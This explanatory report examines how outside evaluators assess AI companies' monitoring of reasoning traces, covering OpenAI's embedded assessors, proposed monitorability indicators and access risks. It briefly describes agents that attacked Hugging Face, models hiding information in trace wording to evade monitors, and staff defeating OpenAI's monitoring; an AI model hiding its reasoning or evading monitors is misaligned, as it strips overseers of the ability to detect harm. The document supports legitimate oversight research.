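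In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic alone might not have told the public about that possibility, and readers still can't judge it for themselves.

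Parliament cannot check the reasoning either. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions, and White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

People trust a financial auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice, partly because accounting has settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI safety has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This is a strong reason to publish as much evidence as possible, although it doesn't show that the evidence has to include raw traces.

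### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had explained why testing a finished model isn't enough. The agents attacked Hugging Face long before anyone would have tested a final version for release.

| Assessor | What its staff can examine | What it publishes | Particular limits |
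|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models at different stages of training, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations | It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | The first phase focuses on that one run |
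| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw traces, selected safety tests and many old transcripts | A report on released models | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal computation of models | Findings as the work progresses | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can also remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

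Transluce's terms explicitly allow its staff to read raw traces. Apollo Research could hardly do its work without such traces. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of the four subjects it studies is whether reasoning about subverting human control would be detectable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which OpenAI keeps much of the control. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. The complete findings, including those about internal-only models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore see problems that the public can't, but this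 is useful only if it acts on them.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

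Von Arx's objection matters even for an evaluator who can read every trace. The traces of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could show how the agents used their message board, but the evaluator would need the staff's messages or recollections to learn why people let the agents continue after the first alert.

Outsiders can also test a monitor by attacking it, which gives stronger evidence than reading about its results. An employee of METR and another of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found weaknesses.

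Google DeepMind's offer is more conditional. It may give outsiders raw traces "to bound latent capabilities", meaning to estimate the most a model could do, if this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. Davies and Bearman quote this as a precedent for access, but it is a weak one because the company decides each time whether the objective justifies access.

### Five things a company could report

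Davies and Bearman want companies to report the same few facts about every model, so that outsiders can see whether monitoring is getting harder. They describe five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work and choose an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen together, the problem began with the earliest broken condition.

| Condition | Indicator | What the company would provide | Audit result for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
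|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs a trace for complex reasoning | Outside access | Raw traces and relevant details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial for all three |
| People can read the trace | Naturalness | A score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial for all three |
| The trace reflects the real computation | Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test | Partial for all three |
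| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial for all three |
| The trace adds something to the record of actions | Uplift | The monitor's results with actions alone, the trace alone and both | Full for all three |

A reasoning trace can be unfaithful in different ways, so checking it takes several tests. The model may invent reasons for an answer it has already settled on, which planted hints can reveal. The trace may also have little to do with the computation the model performs while writing it, in which case editing the trace may change the answer less than it should. Or the model may hide information in its exact wording, so that paraphrasing the trace makes the model perform worse.

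Uplift is the increase in a monitor's detection rate when it reads the trace as well as the actions. In the invented figures for the bank's agents, uplift was 35 percentage points with informative traces and 15 with vaguer ones.

The researchers chose the five from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether there was a proven way to measure it, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a company could collect it, and how likely companies were to agree. They then picked the best candidate for each condition, with a few exceptions. Naturalness scored 18 in total and uplift only 16. About ten other researchers, including some from leading AI companies, commented on the top candidates, but the scores are the researchers' own judgement.

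For the audit, Davies and Bearman reviewed the companies' latest system cards and a year of the companies' research on reasoning traces, up to mid-October 2026. No company reported on all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one company, and they conclude that reporting all five is feasible.

Uplift is the only indicator that any company reports in full. A "partial" mark can mean that a company tested a single subject, published the result in a research paper rather than with the model, or provided summaries instead of raw data. So nobody has yet shown that a company can run the complete set of faithfulness tests for an ordinary release. The marks also measure disclosure rather than monitorability, so OpenAI gets full marks for uplift even though its latest results included a model that was harder to monitor.

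That model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported the decline and released the model anyway. The disclosure attracted plenty of scrutiny, including questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, but Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability. Such pressure could even discourage disclosure, because a company criticised for voluntarily reporting bad news might report less next time, and without outside access nobody would know what it had left out.

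The paper also discusses a proposal by Shah and Dragan that would require a developer moving away from written reasoning to show that monitorability hasn't declined. Unlike a disclosure requirement, this rule could stop a release.

### Would restricted access leak secrets?

Companies object that rivals could copy a model from its traces, that evaluators could leak its design, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman propose addressing these concerns by limiting access to qualified outsiders.

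This mostly answers the worry about copying, because an evaluator needs far fewer traces than a copier. To test the provider's claim that its monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful tasks, an evaluator could plant 20 of them. A monitor that caught only 75 per cent would catch 19 or more of the 20 about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would be fairly convincing evidence that the monitor does better than 75 per cent.

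How the evaluator gets the traces still matters. Davies and Bearman recommend access through an API, which an outsider could use to generate traces in bulk. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group accessed sensitive information, and the stolen key worked only for public models. If the key had given access to raw traces, the thief could have started collecting them. It is safer for evaluators to work on the company's own premises and machines. Where they need an API, a limit on the number of traces would help.

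The objection that architecture details could leak is harder to answer. Someone trying to copy a model needs thousands of traces, but a design idea may fit in one sentence that an evaluator remembers after handing back the laptop. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share details of a model's architecture if they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that the risk of accidental leaks is high. METR (2026) reduces this risk, but does not remove it, by sharing information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

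Evaluators need to consider a model's architecture, because a model that reasons mostly in internal numbers may still produce a normal-looking trace. As a compromise, Greenblatt and colleagues propose that companies report a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. One or two evaluators could check that figure against the design, and everyone else would need only the figure.

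Dangerous content is the weakest objection to restricted access, because specialists who test models for biological or cyber risks already handle such material.

A few evaluators bound by confidentiality also create much less pressure to sanitise traces than a public audience might. The Frontier Model Forum, which raised that worry, recommends publishing standard monitorability scores, since this doesn't require making traces public. A company could still train its models to do well on the tests, which is partly why Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular ones. The drawback is that companies can keep using different tests.

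### What the bank and its customers gain

The bank gains some reason to trust a provider, but little help in choosing one. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies in its pilot, and the companies' own figures come from different tests. The findings also date quickly, because the pilot covered a single month and a provider may have replaced the model by the time the bank reads about it. Davies and Bearman suggest new figures every quarter or with every release.

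An evaluator may also have tested a different monitor from the one that covers the bank. OpenAI's production monitoring was weaker than the version it tailored to one of its tests of Astra. The bank should ask which monitor the evaluators tested and whether that monitor runs on the interface the bank's software uses. Even then, the evaluators won't have tested the model with the bank's instructions, tools and customer records, so the bank still needs to run its own planted tasks.

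Evaluators could also measure how much less a monitor catches when it reads summaries instead of traces, which customers of closed models can't measure themselves. If the monitor caught 19 of 20 harmful tasks from the traces and 13 from the summaries, the bank would know roughly how much its own monitoring misses. The assessors already have access to some of OpenAI's models and monitoring records, so this would be a modest addition to their work.

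A customer who disputes an £84 charge gets no direct help from evaluators, because they don't investigate individual complaints. Evaluators might discover that a model's replies often omit doubts expressed in its reasoning, and the provider might then fix the fault, but the customer would still have to persuade the bank to reopen the case.
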